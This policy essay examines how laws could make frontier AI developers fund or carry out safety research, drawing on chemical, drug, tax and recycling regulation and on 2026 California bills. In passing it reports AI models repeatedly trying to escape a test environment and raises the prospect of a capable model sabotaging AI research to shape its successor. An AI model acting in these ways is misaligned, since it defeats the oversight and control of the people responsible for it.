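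This is a good reason to make developers do the research themselves, rather than pay for it, when the question is how a particular model came to behave as it does. It matters less when outsiders can find the answer by testing a finished model. A levy law could force developers to give university researchers access to unreleased models, but each extra team with access makes theft a little easier. The main drawback of having developers do the research is that the researchers work for the company that would lose money if they found something bad.

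### Testing chemicals on the EPA's orders

Under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can require the companies that produce or import a chemical to test it. The EPA chooses the tests and methods, and the companies find a laboratory. They can appoint one company to handle the testing for all of them, and the others then reimburse it for their shares. If they can't agree on the shares, the EPA sets them, taking market share into account. For a $2 million study, a company with 60% of sales might owe $1.2 million.

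An order like this would solve the problem of the five AI developers and the $150 million research project that none would fund alone, because all five would have to contribute and none could save money by waiting for the others.

Section 4 was weak because it made tests hard to order. Before requiring one, the EPA had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests meant to provide it. It also had to write a full regulation each time, which officials said could take two to ten years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

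In 2016 Congress let the EPA order studies without writing a regulation first. This is faster, but companies can still challenge an order in court. In March 2022 the EPA ordered a study of how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects birds' reproduction. A federal appeals court struck down the order in July 2024 because the agency had not adequately shown why it needed the study.

A two-year delay would make most orders to AI developers pointless, since the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. An AI law could avoid some of the delay by tying the duty to something easy to measure, such as training compute, so that the regulator would not have to show a risk before ordering research on it.

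### "No data, no market"

The European Union chose a trigger of this kind for chemicals. Its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, applies to any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year. The company must register the substance, with data on its hazards, before it can legally sell it, a rule summarised in the regulation as "no data, no market". The regulation specifies the standard tests and requires more of them at higher tonnages. The company puts together the file, but needs the European Chemicals Agency's approval before it starts the longer animal studies. Companies that sell the same substance must normally register together and share the cost of the data.

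By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances under REACH. That is over a hundred times as many as the EPA had ordered tests for by 2005, though many of the REACH files rely on old data rather than new tests.

The quality of the files was much less impressive. German government scientists examined files on the chemicals that companies sold in the largest quantities and reported in 2018 that about a third failed at least one requirement. The European Chemicals Agency found important information missing from roughly three-quarters of the files it checked that year, although it tends to pick files it already suspects are deficient. Companies often skip a test by arguing that it is unnecessary or that results for a similar chemical are enough. These arguments can be good, and they spare animals, but they also cost little. A company with a poor file could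 usually go on selling the chemical while it argued with the agency or collected the missing data.

REACH mostly requires companies to supply data and assess the risks themselves. American drug law goes further and requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Everyone involved roughly agrees on the method, which is to give the drug to some patients and not others and compare what happens to them.

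No such agreement exists for AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest something close to a duty to prove safety. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's models, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, so the example limit is not a very strict one. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if the assessors did their job well, but warn that risk estimates are subjective and that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse them.

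A limit on risk would give developers a stronger reason to do useful research than a minimum share would, because research that didn't reduce the estimated risk wouldn't help them get permission. But there is no accepted way to prove that a model meets the limit, so a strict regulator might reject every model and a lenient one might accept any long report as proof.

### Studies that come after the sale

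Since 2007, US drug law has also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require companies to study drugs already on the market if there are signs of a serious risk or new safety information appears. The FDA must first find that its ordinary monitoring of side effects won't be enough. It then states the question, the company usually designs the study, and the agency reviews the design and sets a timetable with the company.

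Many of these studies start late or never finish. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that companies were legally required or had agreed to do on drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, about a fifth had not started and just over half were complete.

Delay is most serious when the FDA approves a drug early, on limited evidence, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had a trial past its planned completion date. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, went on sale under such an approval in 2011. The larger trial meant to confirm its benefit found none in 2019, but the FDA did not get the drug off the market until 2023. The company was able to sell Makena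 throughout, so it had little reason to hurry.

The FDA can fine a company up to $10 million in one proceeding for failing to carry out a required safety study, a small sum compared with the sales of a successful drug. In 2022, Congress gave the agency a more practical power by letting it require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval.

An AI regulator could do the same by requiring a developer to have the experiment running before release. It could also make continued sales depend on meeting the deadline. AI studies should usually be much quicker than drug trials, because researchers can run thousands of conversations with a model in an afternoon and don't have to recruit patients. Research into why a model behaves as it does is less predictable, so a developer may meet the deadline with a report that doesn't explain the behaviour.

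### India's 2% rule

If developers must spend a minimum share on research, nobody has to ask the right question or judge the answer. India has the best-known example, although its law concerns social causes, not research. The Companies Act of 2013 requires some companies to spend 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health and the environment. It applies to companies with at least 5 billion rupees of net worth, 10 billion of sales or 50 million of profit (then about $800,000). At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why in its annual report. Since 2021, companies have had to put the unspent money into designated funds or accounts, and they can face fines.

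Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared firms just large enough for the law to apply with similar firms it didn't cover, before and after it took effect in 2014. Spending on social causes rose among the firms the law covered. Firms that had spent less than 2% increased their spending towards that minimum, but large firms that had spent more than 2% cut back.

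Some of that convergence would happen without any law, because a firm that is unusually generous one year will often give less the next. But the law plausibly led generous firms to cut back too, because giving impressed people less once everybody had to do it. Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that firms which had given voluntarily spent less after the law and advertised more, apparently to make up for the lost reputation.

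AI developers that present themselves as careful could react the same way. Suppose five developers each use $10 billion of research compute a year. Four put 2% of it into safety and the fifth puts in 8%, so together they spend $1.6 billion on safety. If a law set a floor of 3% and all five moved exactly to it, the total would fall to $1.5 billion. A 4% floor would raise it to $2 billion. Indian firms moved only part of the way, so this example exaggerates the danger, but a floor below the share that the most careful developer already spends could achieve very little.

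The law could forbid any developer to reduce the share it devotes to safety research from the year before. But then a company considering a one-year increase would have to worry about keeping it up forever. Setting a minimum well above present levels would probably be better, if safety researchers can use that much.

India's choice of profit as the base wouldn't work for OpenAI, which is losing money. Most proposals for AI use compute instead.

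### California's bill

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. SB 53 also uses the term "large frontier developer" for companies above its revenue threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said the new bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

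The bill would also cap the share of compute that developers use to build more capable systems. It mainly targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Developers would have to wait before using a new model internally for that work. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

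The minimum share would apply only if the same office decided to require one, after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. Suppose a developer reports that 60% of its compute goes to research and development, 35% to customers and 5% to risk mitigation. The office could order it to raise the 5% to 10%, but would have to explain why and show that it had considered alternatives such as better monitoring.

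These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they resemble the ones that made the EPA so slow. Unlike the EPA, the emergency office would know what each developer was doing, because it would receive monthly reports. It would still have to justify 10% rather than 8% or 15%, and nobody has much evidence on the right figure. A company that disliked the order would probably argue in court that a less burdensome measure would have worked.

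The duty's effect would also depend on what counts as risk mitigation. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes the power as one to make companies do more research into the risks of their tools, but risk mitigation could easily cover more than research. If it included monitoring, the compute that OpenAI uses for its new monitoring system would count towards the share, and a developer might meet a 10% floor without doing any new research.

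The cap alone would not produce safety research either. A developer that had to move chips off capability research could use them to serve paying customers, and most companies would prefer that to running another safety experiment. Whoever drafted the bill seems to have seen this, since the bill gives the office power over both.

Becker argues that companies can't slow down on their own because "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke for the bill, said developers leave out even basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. If that's right, a minimum requirement for all developers would remove that excuse. It would also let a safety team ask its managers for compute without having to show that the work will be profitable.

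The bill has support inside the companies too. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on this and another California bill, reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports both, based on what he has heard of them, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back them. Bonta, the state's attorney general, is a sponsor. His office sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes parts of the bill but worries about using fractions of compute as the measure.

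The worry is fair, because a fraction doesn't fix the amount. Suppose a cap cuts capability research from 64% of a developer's compute to 16%. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year by You's estimate. If a capped developer's compute grew as fast, it would be doing as much capability research as before within a year. A minimum share works the opposite way, since a safety team with a fixed 10% would have four times as much compute after a year, whether or not it had any use for it.

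Congress could also make part of the bill useless by passing the FRONTIER Act, whose limits on state transparency and audit rules could well apply to the monthly reports. Without those reports, the emergency office could hardly enforce any required share.

### A quarter of the compute

Much of the thinking behind such bills comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI progress. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling the speed of its development. A week later, in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out some ways to do it. One is to require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for what they call transparent safety work.

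That leaves 5% for everything else. The hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's illustration has 7% of its compute idle at any time, so the shares would presumably have to exclude idle chips. The 25% is far above what anyone is known to devote to safety research. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only. If half of its compute goes to research and development, safety research gets about 3% of the total, and the proposal would multiply that by about eight.

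This proposal relies mainly on transparency. Deciding whether an experiment is safety research or capability research can be very difficult, so auditors wouldn't try. Instead, the company would have to publish all the code and results from that quarter of its compute, with limited exceptions. If it used the compute to make its models more capable, its competitors would get the improvement too.

Requiring developers to publish their results is clever. It would also let everyone, including universities and small companies, benefit from the work, which is rarely true of polluters' cleanup. The duty would therefore supply shared research that developers otherwise have little reason to fund. But some safety research is dangerous to publish. A good study of how to get past a model's safeguards also contains instructions for doing it, and the exceptions for such work could become large. Nor would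 publication ensure that the research was worth doing. A developer could comply by running an easy test on ten thousand slightly different models and posting all the results.

By November, Dean and Larsen were proposing a cap on capability research without a separate minimum for safety. In their illustration of a slower pace, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51% and research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough and would use it to prepare something more durable.

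The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that the 25% share start only when models reach a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The post calls the Binance theft of October 2026 arguably the most damaging AI attack so far and puts the damage at $3–6 billion. The best public model at the time scored 169. The post assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points. By that rule, a $6 billion loss at 169 becomes about $770 billion at 204, after seven doublings, which is close to the post's figure of $700 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

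The 25% also comes from nuclear power, where the post says safety often takes at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The author admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. Another problem is that safety money for reactors mostly buys concrete, pumps and backup systems that engineers already know how to build. The comparison may be a good guide to what AI companies should spend on safeguards, but it is little help in deciding what they should spend on research.

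The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes the danger seriously but wouldn't require a share of compute now. It would have the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff into safety research, protecting society, or new uses of AI only after the company passed a threshold. This would avoid diverting a quarter of all compute if the danger turned out to be small. But it depends on somebody noticing in time that a company has passed the threshold, and automated AI research could move quickly.

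In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing soon, and wants them to have a workable version when they do.

Lifland and colleagues say the US government could require companies to pace development today, with hardly any preparation. That may be true technically, but a reader of the AI Futures Project blog points out in a comment that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. A president would probably have to stretch emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, or a law on defence production. A new statute such as Becker's would have a stronger legal basis, at least until a court decided how far a state may go.

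### When compute isn't what safety research lacks

All of these shares rest on the assumption that safety researchers could do a lot more with more chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model on that assumption, in which compute for safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk from later, more capable systems. In the model, if the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting extra compute from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

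In the model, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work also has little downside, unless the safety work makes AI systems more capable too. That would help a legislature, which has to set the share long before it has the evidence. But the size of the benefit depends on how much knowledge a given amount of compute produces, and nobody has measured that for AI safety.

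Suppose a 1% increase in compute, with the same researchers, produces 0.2% more useful research. Quadrupling the compute would produce only about 32% more. If the 1% increase instead produces 0.5% more, quadrupling the compute would double the output. A law that requires four times as much compute could therefore lead to anything from a modest improvement to a very large one.

Some evidence suggests that a shortage of compute holds safety research back. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's superalignment team couldn't get enough. AI agents also do a growing share of research, so a developer can now use chips somewhat like extra staff. An agent can run hundreds of experiments overnight that a human team would have spread over months.

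Other evidence suggests that safety research is short of people and ideas. Some of it needs very little compute, and the hardest part is often thinking of an experiment that would distinguish an honest model from one that hides its aims. Somebody also has to check what AI agents find. Lifland and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable model could sabotage AI research and shape its successor to its own aims, so it may be unwise to hand safety research to such a model.

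Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That suits a cap on capability research, because a project that uses few chips hardly affects the total. The same rule would be perverse for a minimum safety share, because a developer would get almost no credit for an excellent study that ran on a few chips, and far less than for a poor study that filled a data centre.

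A legislature could instead set the share in money, as researchers did in 2023 when they called for a third of research budgets to go to safety. A developer could then hire people or buy chips, whichever helped more. But if every developer had to hire at once, they would recruit many of their new staff from universities and independent laboratories, and the public might lose some of the researchers best placed to check the companies' work. The total number of safety researchers would grow only as fast as people could retrain, though capability researchers whose projects had lost their compute might be willing to do so.

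A duty to answer a stated question doesn't depend on whether compute or talent is scarcer. If three people can find out in a week why a model flatters its users, the developer has met the duty. The developer also has to provide a hundred people and a new training run if the question requires them, and the regulator has to decide whether the answer is worth those resources.

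## Enforcement: counting safety research and catching evasion

If a law makes AI developers spend 5% of their research budgets on safety, someone has to read project plans and decide which ones qualify, whereas a waste inspector can weigh glass. The developers write those plans and know how to word them so that a project qualifies.

A levy on revenue mostly avoids this problem, because a developer owes the same amount whatever its staff work on. But a levy still needs a definition of safety research if it gives discounts for funding approved projects or exempts safety experiments from a charge on compute.

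### Borderline cases

Companies have often described training a model to follow instructions as safety work. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train versions of its GPT-3 model. The raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, and the training also made the models somewhat more truthful. Any company would want to make a small model more useful than one a hundred times its size. A legal minimum should therefore exclude such routine work but include research on how the training goes wrong, for instance by teaching a model to flatter people.

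Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, a team led from Stanford used tests based on this work to design H3, a type of model meant to handle long texts faster. In its July measurement, Anthropic left out safety work that also advanced capabilities. That rule is sensible for an estimate but awkward in a law, because a project's effect on capabilities may appear only after the developer has spent the money. An inspector could instead count a project if it was originally planned to answer a safety question, and treat any later work that uses the answer to speed up training as capability research.

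Before launching a model, developers pay people to attack it and look for dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming. Routine red-teaming is product testing, like crash-testing a new car. Suppose 40 people spend six weeks attacking a model, and five of them discover a new type of attack and work out why it succeeds. Only the work of those five should count as safety research.

Security engineering can prevent serious harm by stopping criminals from stealing a model. But any company with valuable secrets does it, mostly with ordinary computer security methods. Containing a model that is trying to get out is less ordinary. OpenAI was doing security engineering when it repaired its test environment after the Hugging Face break-in, but a study of why the models kept trying to escape would be safety research.

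Developers could fairly complain that some of the excluded work prevents more harm than some of the research that counts. A law could require them to report safeguards, testing and security separately, so that they get public credit for this work without counting it toward the research duty.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A regulator might prefer to skip the project plans and require better results on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can go wrong because developers can present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

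The study gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and the study treated anything below 40% as low.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
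|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so the first three safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. A developer could have raised its scores on them by training a bigger model. On the last two safety tests, more capable models tended to do worse.

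A high correlation means that a higher score is poor evidence of extra safety work, though the test still has some value because people want truthful models. Suppose a developer's old model scored 70 on a truthfulness test, and models as capable as its new one usually score 78. If the new one scores 79, the developer has earned credit for about one of the nine points gained.

Those models are now very old, and later studies found a less uniform pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents under pressure would use dangerous tools, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety (1 would be a perfect correlation). A regulator could learn more from this kind of test because a developer can't pass it just by making its model smarter.

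Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of score. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and flags the unsafe ones. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that flags every record catches all the unsafe ones and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

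The tests also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. This may be partly because the first test measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails scores as safe. If a law named one test, developers could choose the models and training methods that score well on it. It would be safer to use several tests, keep some of them secret, and compare the same model with and without a new safety method.

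### Relabelling in China and Britain

Tax authorities have been trying to define research for decades, because many governments give tax breaks for it. Relabelling means reclassifying existing spending to meet a requirement without changing what anyone does. The best estimate of how much relabelling occurs comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), by Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu.

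China cut the tax on profits from 25% to 15% for qualifying high-tech firms that spent enough on research. After 2008, the minimum was 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 60 million and research spending of 25 million. If it reports another 5 million of research, it reaches the 3% minimum and saves 6 million in tax. It can spend the 5 million on hiring scientists, or it can relabel 5 million of office costs as research and keep the full 6 million.

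Chen and his co-authors found that many firms reported research spending just above the minimum for their size. Chinese accounts then included research in administrative expenses, and the other expenses in that category dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which real research would not have caused. Using a model of the firms' choices, they estimated that 24.2% of reported research was other spending relabelled as research.

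A minimum share for AI safety would create a similar threshold, and safety research is probably defined even more loosely than research. But about three-quarters of what the Chinese firms reported was real. Relabelling on this scale would be a good reason to set a higher minimum and check compliance, but not to abandon the minimum.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, examined a random sample of claims for research tax relief and estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the relief in 2020–21, or £1.13 billion. The figure includes honest mistakes as well as relabelling. Since August 2023, companies have had to describe their projects on a separate form, say what uncertainty they were trying to resolve, and name a senior person responsible for the claim. HMRC's later estimates are much lower, but it also assigned many more staff to checking claims.

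Norway asks for the description earlier, since companies must get the Research Council to approve a project before they can claim the country's research tax credit. An AI law could likewise make developers file a short plan before an experiment starts, when they don't yet know how it will turn out. Approval in advance would be slow for small experiments, so it would make sense only for the largest projects.

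The Chinese study also suggests a simple check. A regulator could collect figures for every category of spending from the years before the law took effect. If a developer's spending on safety research then rose by $200 million while its spending on product testing fell by the same amount, an inspector would know to examine whether product testing had been relabeled as safety research.

### Who checks, and who pays them

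California has begun to build a profession that could do this work. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Johnson describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them, an obvious conflict of interest.

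An experiment with polluters shows how much this can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned an auditor to each of these factories, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

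A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, would have kept the weaker arrangement. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would revise the bill, but the wording it called imprecise was in the part on state laws, not the part on evaluators.

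California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, is closer to the Gujarat reform. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes how the state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and report critical safety incidents within 24 hours.

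Bauer-Kahan says it's unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's existing law. If companies can leave out even that, it would be unwise to rely on them to classify thousands of experiments. AB 1's evaluators would check for danger, but evaluators already working inside the companies could also verify the monthly compute reports that SB 27 would require.

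*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the approach behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that the precautions work. Government then checks their claims. The report concludes that California still needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

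Qualified evaluators are scarce, and many of them know each other. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has gone to the state emergency office that would oversee much of AB 1, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to judge its research leniently. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before they can join one would help, but both rules would also leave fewer people willing to do the job.

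### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector would have to start by checking the developer's total chip-hours. A developer could meet a 5% minimum by leaving a data centre out of its report, so the inspector would compare the reported total with purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use.

Large computing clusters keep logs of which team ran each job and for how long. Suppose a developer reports that 5% of its research compute went to safety. An inspector picks 200 of the jobs labelled "safety" at random, with larger jobs more likely to be picked. After reading the code, the original plan and the results, the inspector finds that 40 of the 200 were ordinary product work. The best estimate is then that a fifth of the claimed compute doesn't count, give or take about five or six percentage points, which puts the true safety share at about 4% of research compute. The regulator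 could apply this error rate to the whole claim, which would penalize careless labelling.

Counting salaries toward safety research requires timesheets or interviews, because a researcher may work on safety in the morning and on a product in the afternoon. Interviews are also the best way to find out about experiments the company stopped when the results began to look bad. Staff must be able to answer honestly, so whistleblower protection matters. SB 53 already provides some, and AB 1 would strengthen it.

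Inspectors would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. To protect those secrets, they could do much of the work on the company's premises and leave without copies, as weapons inspectors sometimes do. The regulator would still need a rule for what inspectors may tell the public, since outsiders couldn't judge whether to trust a one-line statement that a developer had complied.

### Fines that a developer earns in minutes

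Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) says this high ceiling is likely to encourage compliance. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

OpenAI took in roughly $109 million a day in the third quarter. At that rate, it earns $1 million in about 13 minutes and $3 million in about 40. These penalties may still have some effect because a public finding that a company lied about safety would embarrass it and might worry its customers. They also apply mainly to missing documents and false statements, which are easy to avoid.

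A duty to fund research would be much more expensive to obey. Suppose a developer must spend $500 million a year on safety research, but spends $300 million and relabels $200 million of other work as safety research. A $1 million fine leaves it $199 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to make cheating unprofitable. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which would be enough.

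Courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum, so it would be more practical to make the developer pay the missing amount, plus a surcharge, into an independent research fund. The penalty would then grow with the shortfall, and the research would still happen. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model unless it pays its share of the regulator's costs. That rule is stronger than any of these fines, though a regulator might hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and banks use.

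### Sellers who never register

Some companies avoid a duty by never registering. Extended producer responsibility (EPR) has had this problem since people began buying from foreign sellers online. A German who orders a lamp from Shenzhen will eventually throw it away in Germany, but the seller may never have paid a German recycling fee.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that online sellers of this kind accounted for about 5–10% of the market for electrical goods. The rate can be far higher on the marketplaces themselves. EucoLight, which represents Europe's lamp recycling organisations, checked LED bulbs on online platforms in several countries and found that 76% didn't comply with EPR rules. EucoLight has an interest in a high figure because its members lose money from noncompliance, but even half that rate would be very high. If sellers with a tenth of the market pay nothing and recycling costs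 stay the same, honest producers have to pay about 11% more.

Governments responded by making the marketplaces responsible. Since 2022, France has required platforms to either check that their sellers are registered or pay the sellers' fees. Germany banned platforms from listing unregistered sellers of packaged goods in July 2022 and extended the rule to electronics in 2023. The number of companies on the German packaging register more than doubled, partly because the law also began to require more types of company to register. Making platforms responsible works because a government can find one large platform much more easily than 100,000 small sellers. But a registered seller can still underreport, for example by declaring one tonne of packaging when it ships ten.

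A regulator would easily find frontier developers, because there are few of them and they advertise their models. It would struggle to make a developer pay if the company had no office, staff or bank account in the country.

### Foreign and open-weight models

The obvious remedy is to require compliance from every developer that sells in a market, as the EU does for chemicals. A developer that moved its data centre abroad would then still have to comply.

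Few developers would leave a market as large as the United States or the EU to avoid paying 0.4% of their sales there, but an expensive research order might drive some out. In 2024 Meta kept an image-processing version of its Llama model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A single American state has less bargaining power, although California is unusual because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

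Open-weight models are harder to cover, since a foreign developer can publish one for free and have no sales to tax. But many businesses pay a hosting company to run such models, and the law could treat the host like an online marketplace. At a rate of 0.4%, a host that earned $500 million a year from a foreign model would owe $2 million. People who ran the model on their own computers would still pay nothing, but researchers funded by the levy could study it without asking its developer for access.

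A condition on sales also misses a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. Duties on cloud providers could help in such cases. According to LegiPlex, SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to have procedures for customers who bought enough compute to train a powerful model, including checks on how they planned to use the compute. Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the group of experts whose work led to SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

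Cloud providers know who their customers are and how many chips they rent, so they could tell a regulator about a large training run while it was still going on. They couldn't say whether the customer was doing enough safety research. They also have no information about developers that use their own data centres, as Google and Meta do, and a customer could split its work between several providers. Reports from cloud companies are useful for finding developers the regulator has missed, but they can't replace inspections.

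### Staying just below the threshold

Companies often adjust their operations to stay under a legal threshold. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms with 49. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run at 9.9×10^25 operations to stay below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The law makes this a little harder by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run.

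Developers may also drop below the threshold without trying. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train would take only 2.5×10^25 two years later, and SB 53 would no longer cover it. Mowshowitz notes that AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25. An equally capable model would fall below that within another year.

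The California legislature expected some of this. It acknowledged in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. AB 1's $100 million spending test should be harder to avoid than a compute threshold, because it applies to the whole company rather than one model. A developer could split itself into several firms, so the law would have to add up the spending of companies under common ownership. The test would still miss a small company that had copied a dangerous capability cheaply. That is acceptable for a duty to fund research, since such a company couldn't pay much anyway, but safety rules would need a different threshold.

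### Congress and the states

California's and New York's plans all depend on what Congress allows, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws (pre-emption). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group is largely right about a president acting alone. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with powers Congress has given it.

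Congress has considered several proposals to pre-empt state AI laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has its own limits on state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text.

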